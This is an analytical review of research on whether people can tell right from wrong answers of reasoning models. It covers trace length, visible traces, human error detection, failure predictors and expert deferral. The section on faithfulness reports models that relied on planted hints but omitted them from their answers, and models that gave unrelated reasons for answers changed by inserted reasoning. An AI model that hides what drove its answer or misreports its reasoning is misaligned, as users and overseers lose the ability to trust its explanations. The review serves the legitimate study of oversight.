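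A summary of the reasoning is a poor substitute for the token count, because a model can condense a long trace and a short one into the same few sentences. Someone using a chat window may have only the waiting time to judge by. *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* timed answers to exam questions in oral and maxillofacial surgery. o3 took a median of 2.5 seconds when it was wrong and 2.0 seconds when it was right, while GPT-4o showed no difference. The middle half of o3's times ran from 1.8 to 4.5 seconds for wrong answers and from 1.5 to 3.4 for right ones, so most waiting times were compatible with either a right or a wrong answer. De Varda and colleagues counted tokens instead of seconds because processing time depends heavily on the hardware. A busy server could easily add half a second to a right answer, which is the whole difference between o3's medians.

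## What readers learn from visible reasoning traces

A user who can open a trace can see more than its length. The text might show the model misreading the question, or reaching the right answer and then dropping it. But for the user to detect a wrong answer this way, the trace has to reflect what produced the answer and contain a sign of the error that a person can recognise. The user then has to read that part and conclude that this answer is wrong. If each of these four conditions held 80% of the time, independently of the others, users would detect only 41% of errors from the trace.

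### What products show

Many users never see the raw trace. Products may hide it, have a smaller model summarise it, or show only a status label such as "planning" or "evaluating" (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026, *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show summaries (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*). DeepSeek-R1 was one of the few models that revealed the complete trace when Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) built the reading tool described in *RETRACE*.

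Most experiments on how people read reasoning traces use text that users of the leading chat products don't see. Those users see either a status label, which gives them nothing to check, or a summary, which may leave out the step that went wrong.

### Whether the trace reflects what produced the answer

A trace is faithful if it accurately reflects what led the model to its answer. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they usually introduce a cause themselves. They add a misleading hint to a question, such as a claim that a professor favours a certain option, and check whether a model that picks that option mentions the hint in its trace.

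Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA, with hints added. In 10,506 responses, the model chose the wrong option that the hint pointed to. Young searched the trace and the answer text separately for keywords related to the hint.

| Where the keywords appeared | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
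| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The hint appeared in the full trace in 88% of these responses, but in the answer in 33%. Models differed widely. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its traces but in none of its 819 answers. When DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint in its trace, it left it out of the answer only 24% of the time.

The 88% figure probably overstates faithfulness. Young's keywords include "consistent", "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", which can appear in a trace for reasons unrelated to the hint. A model can also mention a hint without acknowledging that it relied on it. And some models would have chosen the hinted option anyway, so there was no influence to report. Young recounts that Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found rates as low as 25% in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, which introduced this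 kind of test for reasoning models. Young also reports that the method used to classify the traces can by itself shift measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points, so neither figure deserves much weight.

Asking a model afterwards why it gave an answer seems to be less reliable than reading its trace. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted short pieces of reasoning into the traces of three models. The insertions reliably changed the answers, so the text of a trace influences what comes after it. But when asked to explain the changed answers, the models left out extreme insertions in more than 90% of their explanations and gave unrelated reasons instead.

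Some parts of a trace may also influence the answer more than others. Young cites work in which models often settled on an answer early and kept writing, and other work in which text after the first 70% to 85% of a trace had less and less effect on the answer. A long series of checks near the end can therefore reassure a reader even though it had little chance of changing the answer.

Experiments that plant hints in prompts test only one kind of influence, and the user who wrote the prompt already knows about it. When a model mistakes an altered puzzle for the famous original, nobody planted the cause of the error. Even if the trace doesn't faithfully record how the model reached its answer, a proof in it that doesn't fit the puzzle gives the reader a reason to check that answer.

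### Which signs go with right answers

The next requirement is a sign that a reader can recognise. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, had GPT-4o label 15,282 responses from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The labels cover nine behaviours, such as correcting an earlier step or expressing doubt. For each behaviour, the researchers calculated

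lift = accuracy when the behaviour is present − accuracy when it is absent

To control for difficulty, the researchers also had the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer each of 250 math problems eight times and compared its responses to the same problem. The table shows results for text-only models, with lift in percentage points.

| Behaviour | Lift over all responses | Lift within the same problem (reasoning model) |
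|---|---|---|
| Certainty matches the strength of the reasoning | +79.6 | +30.5 |
| Corrects an earlier step | +12.4 | +26.7 |
| Considers several hypotheses | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| Expresses doubt | −13.9 | +0.6 |

Responses that expressed doubt were wrong more often overall, but among responses to the same problem, doubt was unrelated to whether the answer was wrong. Doubt was a sign that the problem was hard, so a reader who already knows that learns little from it. Reasoning models expressed doubt in 25% to 85% of their responses, depending on the benchmark, compared with 4% to 28% for ordinary models.

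The strongest sign that a response is right, GPT-4o's judgment that the model's certainty was justified, is the least useful to a reader. GPT-4o received the official answer along with each response, so it could easily have judged the certainty justified because the answer was right. Responses with this label were right 99.6% of the time, which is consistent with this. A user has no official answer and would have to check the reasoning to decide whether the certainty was justified. Knowing the answer may also have made GPT-4o more willing to call a change of mind a correction when the response ended up right.

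Reasoning models often recover from mistakes, so a trace with an obvious mistake may still lead to a correct answer. Nyandwi and colleagues calculated how often a model was right when GPT-4o had found at least one failure in the model's response, such as an invalid inference, a factual error or a skipped step.

| Benchmark | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 40.8% | 17.8% |
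| MMLU-Pro (knowledge questions) | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| VisualPuzzles | 23.0% | 8.4% |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 45.9% | 47.5% |
| MMMU (knowledge questions with images) | 32.9% | 33.8% |
| LogiQA2 (logical arguments) | 11.1% | 24.5% |

If a user rejected every MATH-500 answer with a flawed trace, they would reject a right answer two times in five with a reasoning model, but less than one time in five with an ordinary model. Among flawed responses, accuracy was 39 percentage points higher when the model corrected itself. A reader who finds a mistake should therefore check for a later correction before rejecting the answer.

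LogiQA2 is an exception partly because GPT-4o counted shortcuts as failures. Ordinary models took shortcuts in 34% of responses there, against 20% for reasoning models, and the shortcuts often led to the right answer. Some of these "recoveries" therefore involved no mistake. When GPT-4o found no failure, both kinds of model were right 96% to 99% of the time. A reader without the official answer would miss some failures, so a trace that looks clean is weaker evidence of a correct answer than these figures suggest.

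### How much people read

Felder and colleagues cite an average of more than 15,000 tokens per mathematics question for a small version of DeepSeek-R1. That is roughly 11,000 words, which would take about 45 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, and few people would spend that long reading an answer they expect to be right.

Felder and colleagues built a tool to make traces easier to read. It uses another language model to divide a trace into phases, such as defining the problem, finding a first solution and checking it. It displays the phases as blocks or a timeline, and the reader can open any phase to see the original text. Eighteen people each studied three of DeepSeek-R1's traces, one as plain text and one in each of the two displays. One participant described the plain text as "mainly scrolling endlessly", and another admitted to giving up on reading it.

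Participants wrote better summaries of the model's strategy with the displays (a median of 1.5 points out of 2, compared with 1.0), and the block display significantly reduced their workload. They also estimated far more accurately how much of a trace was checking, though the displays showed this share directly.

The displays did not improve participants' judgements of whether the answer was right. With plain text, 17 of 18 judgements were correct, compared with 17 and 16 with the two displays. The problems were too easy to show a benefit. One asked how many clips Natalia sold in total if 48 friends bought one each in April and she sold half as many in May, and anyone can work out that the answer is 72 without opening the trace. On the other two problems, participants could also check the answer against the text or the clues.

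Checking made up 65% of the steps in the trace about the clips and 88% of those in one about the dates of a medieval war. Some participants became more doubtful when they saw so many repeated checks, but most linked their confidence to understanding the trace better. The same trace can therefore make some readers more confident and others less so, even when they agree on what it contains.

### Catching planted errors

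Researchers usually test whether people notice mistakes in reasoning by editing a sound chain of reasoning, so that they know where the error is. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 crowd workers one everyday moral situation, with an image, a model's verdict and its reasoning. The reasoning was either clean or contained one planted error: a missing premise or step, a contradiction, or an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the system.

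| Reasoning | Said there was an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

When the reasoning had no planted error, 15.5% of readers still reported an error. A planted omission raised that share by only 24 points, while the other planted errors raised it by 51 to 54 points. An omission leaves nothing odd on the page to notice, and some readers may have thought the missing step was too obvious to state. Park and colleagues found that omissions were the most common error in unaltered reasoning from six current models.

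Many surprising failures of reasoning models resemble omissions. For example, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes overlooked a connection in Rameshkumar and colleagues' graphs, and those traces would look sound to anyone who didn't compare them with the original list of connections.

Agreement and trust were correlated at 0.82, and participants who agreed more were somewhat less likely to report an error (−0.29). Park and colleagues take this to mean that people judge the reasoning by whether they like the verdict. That is plausible, but noticing an error could also make people disagree, and someone who generally likes AI would probably give high ratings to everything. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the researchers didn't control who agreed.

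Tone mattered less than people often assume. Participants reported an error in 47.0% of cases when the wording was neutral and 40.5% when the reasoning used phrases such as "without doubt", while trust was the same. The average of these figures is well below the detection rates for flawed reasoning, so they seem to include cases where the reasoning had no errors. Part of the drop could therefore come from fewer false alarms rather than more missed errors.

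Readers might catch more omissions if they are told what to look for, but Park and colleagues tested this only on models acting as checkers. The models found 31% of omissions when asked a general question about errors and 79% when the prompt listed the types of error. The false alarm rate was 20% in both cases.

People can do much better with short, conventional reasoning. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) had 50 people look for planted mistakes in GPT-5 outputs of about four steps, and compared several ways of laying out the same solution.

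| Layout | Found the faulty step | False alarms on correct reasoning | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step by step | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Series of subproblems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| General template, then solution | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

Participants' favourite layout was among the worst for finding errors. The false-alarm rates are less informative because they could come from as few as two false alarms in 26 judgements for the plain layout and five in 24 for the subproblems. Participants also saw the same problem in every layout, so a planted error could stand out against the correct versions. The 95.5% is probably close to the best that readers can do, and is weak evidence of how well they would find one wrong step among hundreds.

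Park's and Lim's participants also had an advantage over ordinary users, because the researchers had asked them to look for errors. Neither study used a reasoning model's long raw trace.

### Showing the trace or hiding it

An experiment on visible reasoning traces has to report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, because a trace can make people more trusting without making them better at telling the two apart. In that case, they accept more right answers and equally more wrong ones. The trace has helped them if they accept more right answers but no more wrong ones.

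Palod and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. They recruited high-school graduates, who would know the basics but probably couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents per correct judgement. There were 25 people in each of five groups:

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference in points |
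|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the raw trace accepted more right answers than people who saw no trace, but no more wrong ones. They also told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw arguments on both sides. The share of accepted answers that were wrong, which the researchers used to measure false trust, fell from 47.3% without a trace to 41.9% with one. These figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell the difference.

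The apparent benefit of the trace is also uncertain, because each percentage comes from about 100 judgements. The 15-point improvement in discrimination has a margin of error of about 19 points, even if all the judgements were independent. People accepted about half of the wrong answers in every group, so seeing the trace didn't protect them from those errors.

Readers can't have read much of the traces, either. The researchers expected the whole session to take 20 minutes, which leaves at most two and a half minutes per problem, or time for about 600 words. Readers probably skimmed for a general impression. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they didn't. But this impression was a poor guide, since the published percentages imply that 45% of the answers were wrong when readers found the trace helpful, compared with 56% when they didn't.

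Other experiments used explanations written for the reader instead of raw traces, and their results are less favourable. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people solved visual puzzles alone, then saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, and then its explanation. Seeing the answer improved their accuracy. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions, and much of the increase came when the predictions were wrong. That result comes from an exploratory analysis. Palod and colleagues report that Steyvers and colleagues (2025) also found that people overestimate a model's accuracy when they see its default explanations.

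Displayed thinking can also affect trust for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people discussed personal problems with a chatbot that showed supportive thoughts, expert-sounding thoughts or none before it replied. The display changed how empathetic and trustworthy people found the chatbot.

Whether a trace helps may depend on how well the user knows the problem. In Palod and colleagues' study, participants who said they couldn't solve a problem made the right judgement 47% of the time without the trace and 59% with it. For those who said they knew the answer immediately, the figures were 80% without it and 64% with it. The second group probably contributed only a few dozen judgements per condition, so the apparent harm could be chance. But these participants were like users with an easy problem, and comparing the model's answer with their own worked at least as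 well for them as reading its reasoning.

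## Whether users can predict the errors in advance

A reasoning trace is only available once the model has answered, and reading it takes time. Knowing beforehand which tasks the model will get wrong would save time. Users can predict the errors themselves, ask the model to predict them, or use a statistical predictor fitted to the model's past results.

### What a prediction is worth

Suppose a user gives a model 100 tasks, of which 80 look easy and 20 look hard, and the model gets ten wrong. Checking a task costs $5 and always reveals any error, while each missed error costs $100. If difficulty concordance is strong, nine of the ten errors are in the tasks that look hard, compared with only three if it is weak.

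| Policy | Missed errors, strong concordance | Total cost | Missed errors, weak concordance | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 10 | $1,000 | 10 | $1,000 |
| Check 20 tasks at random | 8 on average | $900 | 8 on average | $900 |
| Check the 20 that look hard | 1 | $200 | 7 | $800 |
| Check everything | 0 | $500 | 0 | $500 |

Checking the tasks that look hard saves $700 compared with checking tasks at random when concordance is strong, but only $100 when it is weak. When it is weak, the user would do better to check everything.

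A check is worthwhile if the chance of an error times the cost of missing it exceeds the cost of the check, which here means an error rate above 5%. The model fails on 1.25% of the easy-looking tasks in the strong case and 8.75% in the weak one, so checking them is worthwhile only in the weak case. If a missed error cost $1,000, the threshold would fall to 0.5%, and checking them would be worthwhile in both cases. The error rate below which a region is safe therefore depends on the cost of a missed error.

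Real checks also miss errors. In Palod and colleagues' study, people accepted about half of the wrong answers. If a check finds only half the errors, the threshold doubles to 10%. In the weak case, checking the easy-looking tasks is then no longer worth the money, even though those tasks contain seven of the ten errors.

The AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, can also be used to compare predictions made in advance. If ties count as half, the user's division of tasks into easy and hard has an AUROC of 0.89 with strong concordance and 0.56 with weak concordance.

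### What people expect of a model

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people tend to overestimate AI agents relative to themselves. They also expect an agent's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) shows how such expectations can make a better model worse in use. For example, one model might do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is right wherever the first one is. But a user who sees it solve multivariable problems may well trust it with single-variable ones too. If the user asks the same number of questions of each kind, a third of the answers will be wrong, while someone who uses the first model only for arithmetic will get no wrong answers.

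Vafa and colleagues asked survey participants to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Participants then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants didn't change their estimate.

The researchers then trained BERT, a small language model, to predict people's estimates, and compared its predictions with the answers of eight models. When right and wrong answers had equal weight, these predictions fitted GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569, and Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, worst, with 0.466. When wrong answers had 99 times the weight of right ones, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca highest, at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false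 confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

The figures support a weaker conclusion. With a weight of 99, the score is almost entirely people's average doubt about questions the model got wrong. On such questions, people would have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right and Alpaca about 61%, a difference that could be random with 500 sampled pairs of questions. The ranking under equal weights may also be weak evidence about people's expectations. Someone who gave every question a 62% chance would score 0.56 with a model that is right 75% of the time and 0.46 with one that is right 35% of the time. The results are therefore compatible with people barely being able to tell which questions any of the models would get right. All eight models also predate reasoning models, and people have had more practice with chatbots since.

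Experts judging tasks in their own field did much better. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) uses 405 questions from recent studies in physics, chemistry and biology. Each question describes an experiment, and the task is to predict its outcome. Experts answered questions from their own subfields and rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible the outcome was to predict without running the experiment. They were right about 20% of the time overall, but their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on the most feasible.

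The 15 models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 14% and 26%. The models' accuracy also rose with the experts' ratings of feasibility and fell with their ratings of difficulty. A researcher could therefore use an expert's rating to decide which of a model's predictions deserve some trust.

However, the experts rated the questions while answering them, which takes far more effort than a glance at a task, and they rated the question rather than the model's chances. The format may also explain part of the match. Models were generally more accurate on multiple-choice questions than on numerical ones, and experts may have found the multiple-choice questions more feasible too. The group with 80% accuracy was also small, containing at most a quarter of the questions if experts were right 20% of the time overall.

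On exams, human difficulty can mislead in the other direction. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models questions from a medical licensing exam, an English reading test and the SAT, an American college admission test, all with difficulty levels from real students. The correlation between difficulty for students and difficulty for models was only 0.13 on the medical exam, and the highest was 0.39, on SAT mathematics.

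Most of the mismatch came from questions that were hard for students but easy for models. On the medical exam, more than 90% of the models solved 70% of the questions in the hardest third. Questions from the easiest third that most models failed were rare, at no more than 1.3% on any test. On these exams, a user who checked only the answers to hard-looking questions would mostly be checking correct answers. But the 1.3% counts only questions that most models failed, so it doesn't show how often any one model fails on an easy question.

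### Asking the model

In *SciPredict*, the models also rated their own confidence, the difficulty of each question and the feasibility of predicting its outcome. Their accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. A user who acted only on a model's most confident predictions would have been right about as often as one who picked predictions at random.

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) compared 38 models' difficulty ratings with their results on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. In a fresh conversation, each model rated each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. The models then answered each problem five times, with and without a red herring, a short passage that looks relevant but does not change the solution. The table groups the problems by each model's own rating.

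| Model's rating of the problem | Right without red herring | Right with red herring | Loss in points | Never solved without red herring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest quarter | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 | 14.2% |
| Second quarter | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 | 12.8% |
| Third quarter | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 | 20.4% |
| Hardest quarter | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 | 42.3% |

The ratings had a correlation of −0.185 with accuracy, so they explain about 3% of its variation. They identified the hardest quarter of problems, but accuracy in the two easiest quarters was practically the same. Even in those two quarters, the models got a third of the problems wrong when there was no red herring.

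The red herring reduced accuracy most on the problems the models rated easiest. This is partly because a model that never solves a problem can't do worse on it, and such cases were three times as common in the hardest quarter as in the easiest. The loss in accuracy shrank by an average of 1.8 percentage points for each additional rating point. When Akimitsu left out the problems that a model had solved less than half the time, this fell to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. The average loss on the remaining problems was 21 points, so red herrings clearly matter, but it is less certain that they matter most on problems rated easy.

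Models that reason by default lost 11.4 points and those with no reasoning mode lost 13.9, a difference that could be due to chance. The models also rated the versions with a red herring as slightly easier than the originals, though this could be due to chance too.

Akimitsu suggests that human reviewers are least likely to check the problems a model flags as routine. The experiment included no human ratings, so it can't show whether these problems look easy to people. The warning still applies to someone who asks the model which answers need checking.

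Asking a model directly for its chance of success works somewhat better. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. The researchers switched reasoning off for this test because a reasoning model could solve the task in its hidden trace before giving the estimate. This is also a problem in practice, since a reasoning model may take as long to give an estimate as to give the answer.

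Li and colleagues asked models to estimate how hard each exam question was for students. They compared these estimates with the students' results and with the models' own errors.

| Model | Correlation with student difficulty | AUROC for the model's own errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-32B without reasoning | 0.31 | 0.57 |
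| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 0.36 | 0.59 |

GPT-5 answered 95% of the questions correctly, compared with 91% for GPT-4.1, but its estimates of how hard students would find them matched the students' results less well. Models tended to underestimate the difficulty for students, and their estimates resembled one another's more than they resembled the students' results. When Li and colleagues told models to play a weak, average or strong student and averaged the estimates, the correlation with the students' results rose to 0.47 for GPT-5 and 0.51 for GPT-4.1.

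The average AUROC for the models' own errors was 0.56, the same as for the user's guess under weak concordance in the delegation example. Li and colleagues conclude that models fail to predict their own limitations. But they asked each model about students rather than itself, and showed it the correct answer, so this was not a fair test of whether a model can predict its own failure on a question it hasn't yet answered.

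### Predicting success from a task's demands

A statistical predictor doesn't depend on anyone's impression of how hard a task is overall. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* describes a method called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", which works in four steps:

1. A language model rates the task on 18 scales, using written rubrics. A rating of 0 means the task doesn't require the ability at all, and the top level is 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how large the task is. A separate figure measures how hard the answer is to guess.
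2. The researchers run the model they want to predict on 16,108 rated questions from 20 benchmarks. For each scale, they plot how its success rate falls as the demand rises. At each level, they leave out questions that make a higher demand on any other scale.
3. They fit a curve to each plot. The model's ability on that scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, and the 18 abilities together form its profile.
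4. They compare a new task's demands with the profile. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and the task's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low.

For more precise predictions, the researchers use the ratings and the model's past results to train a random forest, which combines many simple decision trees. The forest then estimates the model's probability of success on each new task.

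*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes the ratings as what a fully competent solver would need to answer correctly, so they can reflect difficulties that a user overlooks. Ten simple additions, marked correct only if all ten are right, require no more mathematical skill than one, but they get a higher rating for size. The size rating could help a user spot long mechanical work that looks easy.

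The table shows the predictor's AUROC for three reasoning models and, in the last two rows, two ordinary models. For the second and third columns, the researchers left whole tasks or whole benchmarks out of the training data.

| Model | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
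| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

If ten of 100 tasks contain errors and the user checks the 20 rated riskiest, they would typically find six or seven of the errors with an AUROC of 0.85 and about four with an AUROC of 0.71, assuming the risk scores follow normal distributions. They would find two on average by checking 20 tasks at random. The predictor is therefore useful even for a reasoning model on unfamiliar material, but the user would still miss more than half the errors in that case.

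The predicted probabilities were accurate on average. For o1, they differed from actual success rates by about one percentage point on familiar tasks, three on new tasks and one and a half on new benchmarks. But a predictor that gave every familiar task o1's average success rate of 84% would also be accurate on average, even though it wouldn't show which tasks o1 was more likely to fail.

The researchers attribute the weaker results on new benchmarks partly to gaps in their test material and partly to a shortage of questions hard enough for the strongest models. The results may also be weaker because reasoning models' remaining errors depend less on the demands the rubrics measure. On new benchmarks, the random forest predictor lost almost all its advantage over a language model the researchers had fine-tuned to predict o1's results (0.710 against 0.704), though it took four seconds to train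 and the language model took 300 hours.

As with trace length, an AUROC on such a varied set of questions may largely reflect how well the predictor separates easy questions from hard ones. If a task has low demands on every scale, the predictor will forecast success. It could then miss the same failures on easy tasks that a user would miss, unless the scale for unusual tasks identifies them.

Another kind of predictor uses the model's internal activity before it starts writing. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained simple classifiers on this activity to predict when the majority of five answers would be wrong. The classifiers predicted this better than human difficulty did at every level of reasoning tested. As the models reasoned more, model difficulty diverged further from human difficulty, but the length of their traces followed human difficulty more closely. At high effort, a long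 trace may therefore partly reflect how hard people would find the problem rather than how likely the model is to fail. This method requires access to the model's internals, which most users of commercial chat products don't have.

### Handing doubtful questions to a person

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Fail Fast, or Ask*, tested a scheme that gives a human expert the questions a model is most at risk of getting wrong. They used 500 questions from the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. They measured risk by the length of the model's reasoning trace, so the scheme predicts errors before anyone checks the answer, but only after the model has produced it.

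Qwen3's 235-billion-parameter model got 14 questions wrong (2.8%). When Zellinger and Thomson deferred the 7.5% of questions with the longest traces, the error rate on the rest fell to about 1%. This implies that the model got about nine of the 38 deferred questions wrong, compared with about one expected in a random selection of 38. When they deferred 20% of questions for DeepSeek-R1, its accuracy on the rest rose from 94% to 97%. Deferral did not improve o3's results, possibly because of how OpenAI optimises its models' reasoning. A deferral scheme that works for one reasoning model therefore needs to be tested again before it is used with another.

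To save time, Zellinger and Thomson also put a faster model without reasoning, Llama 3.1 405B, in front of the reasoning model. It answers each question and estimates the probability that its answer is right. If the estimate is high, the user gets that answer. The question goes to the reasoning model if the estimate is middling, and straight to the expert if it is low.

When the fast model handled 60% of the questions without DeepSeek-R1, the average response time fell by 37% and the cost by 46%. Response time fell less than expected because the questions that still reached R1 were harder and took it longer. Accuracy on the questions that didn't go to the expert, averaged over deferral rates from 0% to 20%, dropped from 96% to 91%. R1 alone, with no expert, got 94% right.

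These results also assume an expert who answers instantly and never makes a mistake. The deferred questions are among the hardest in an already difficult set, and Qwen3 gets about 29 of its 38 right. An expert who got fewer than that right would leave the user with more wrong answers than the model alone.
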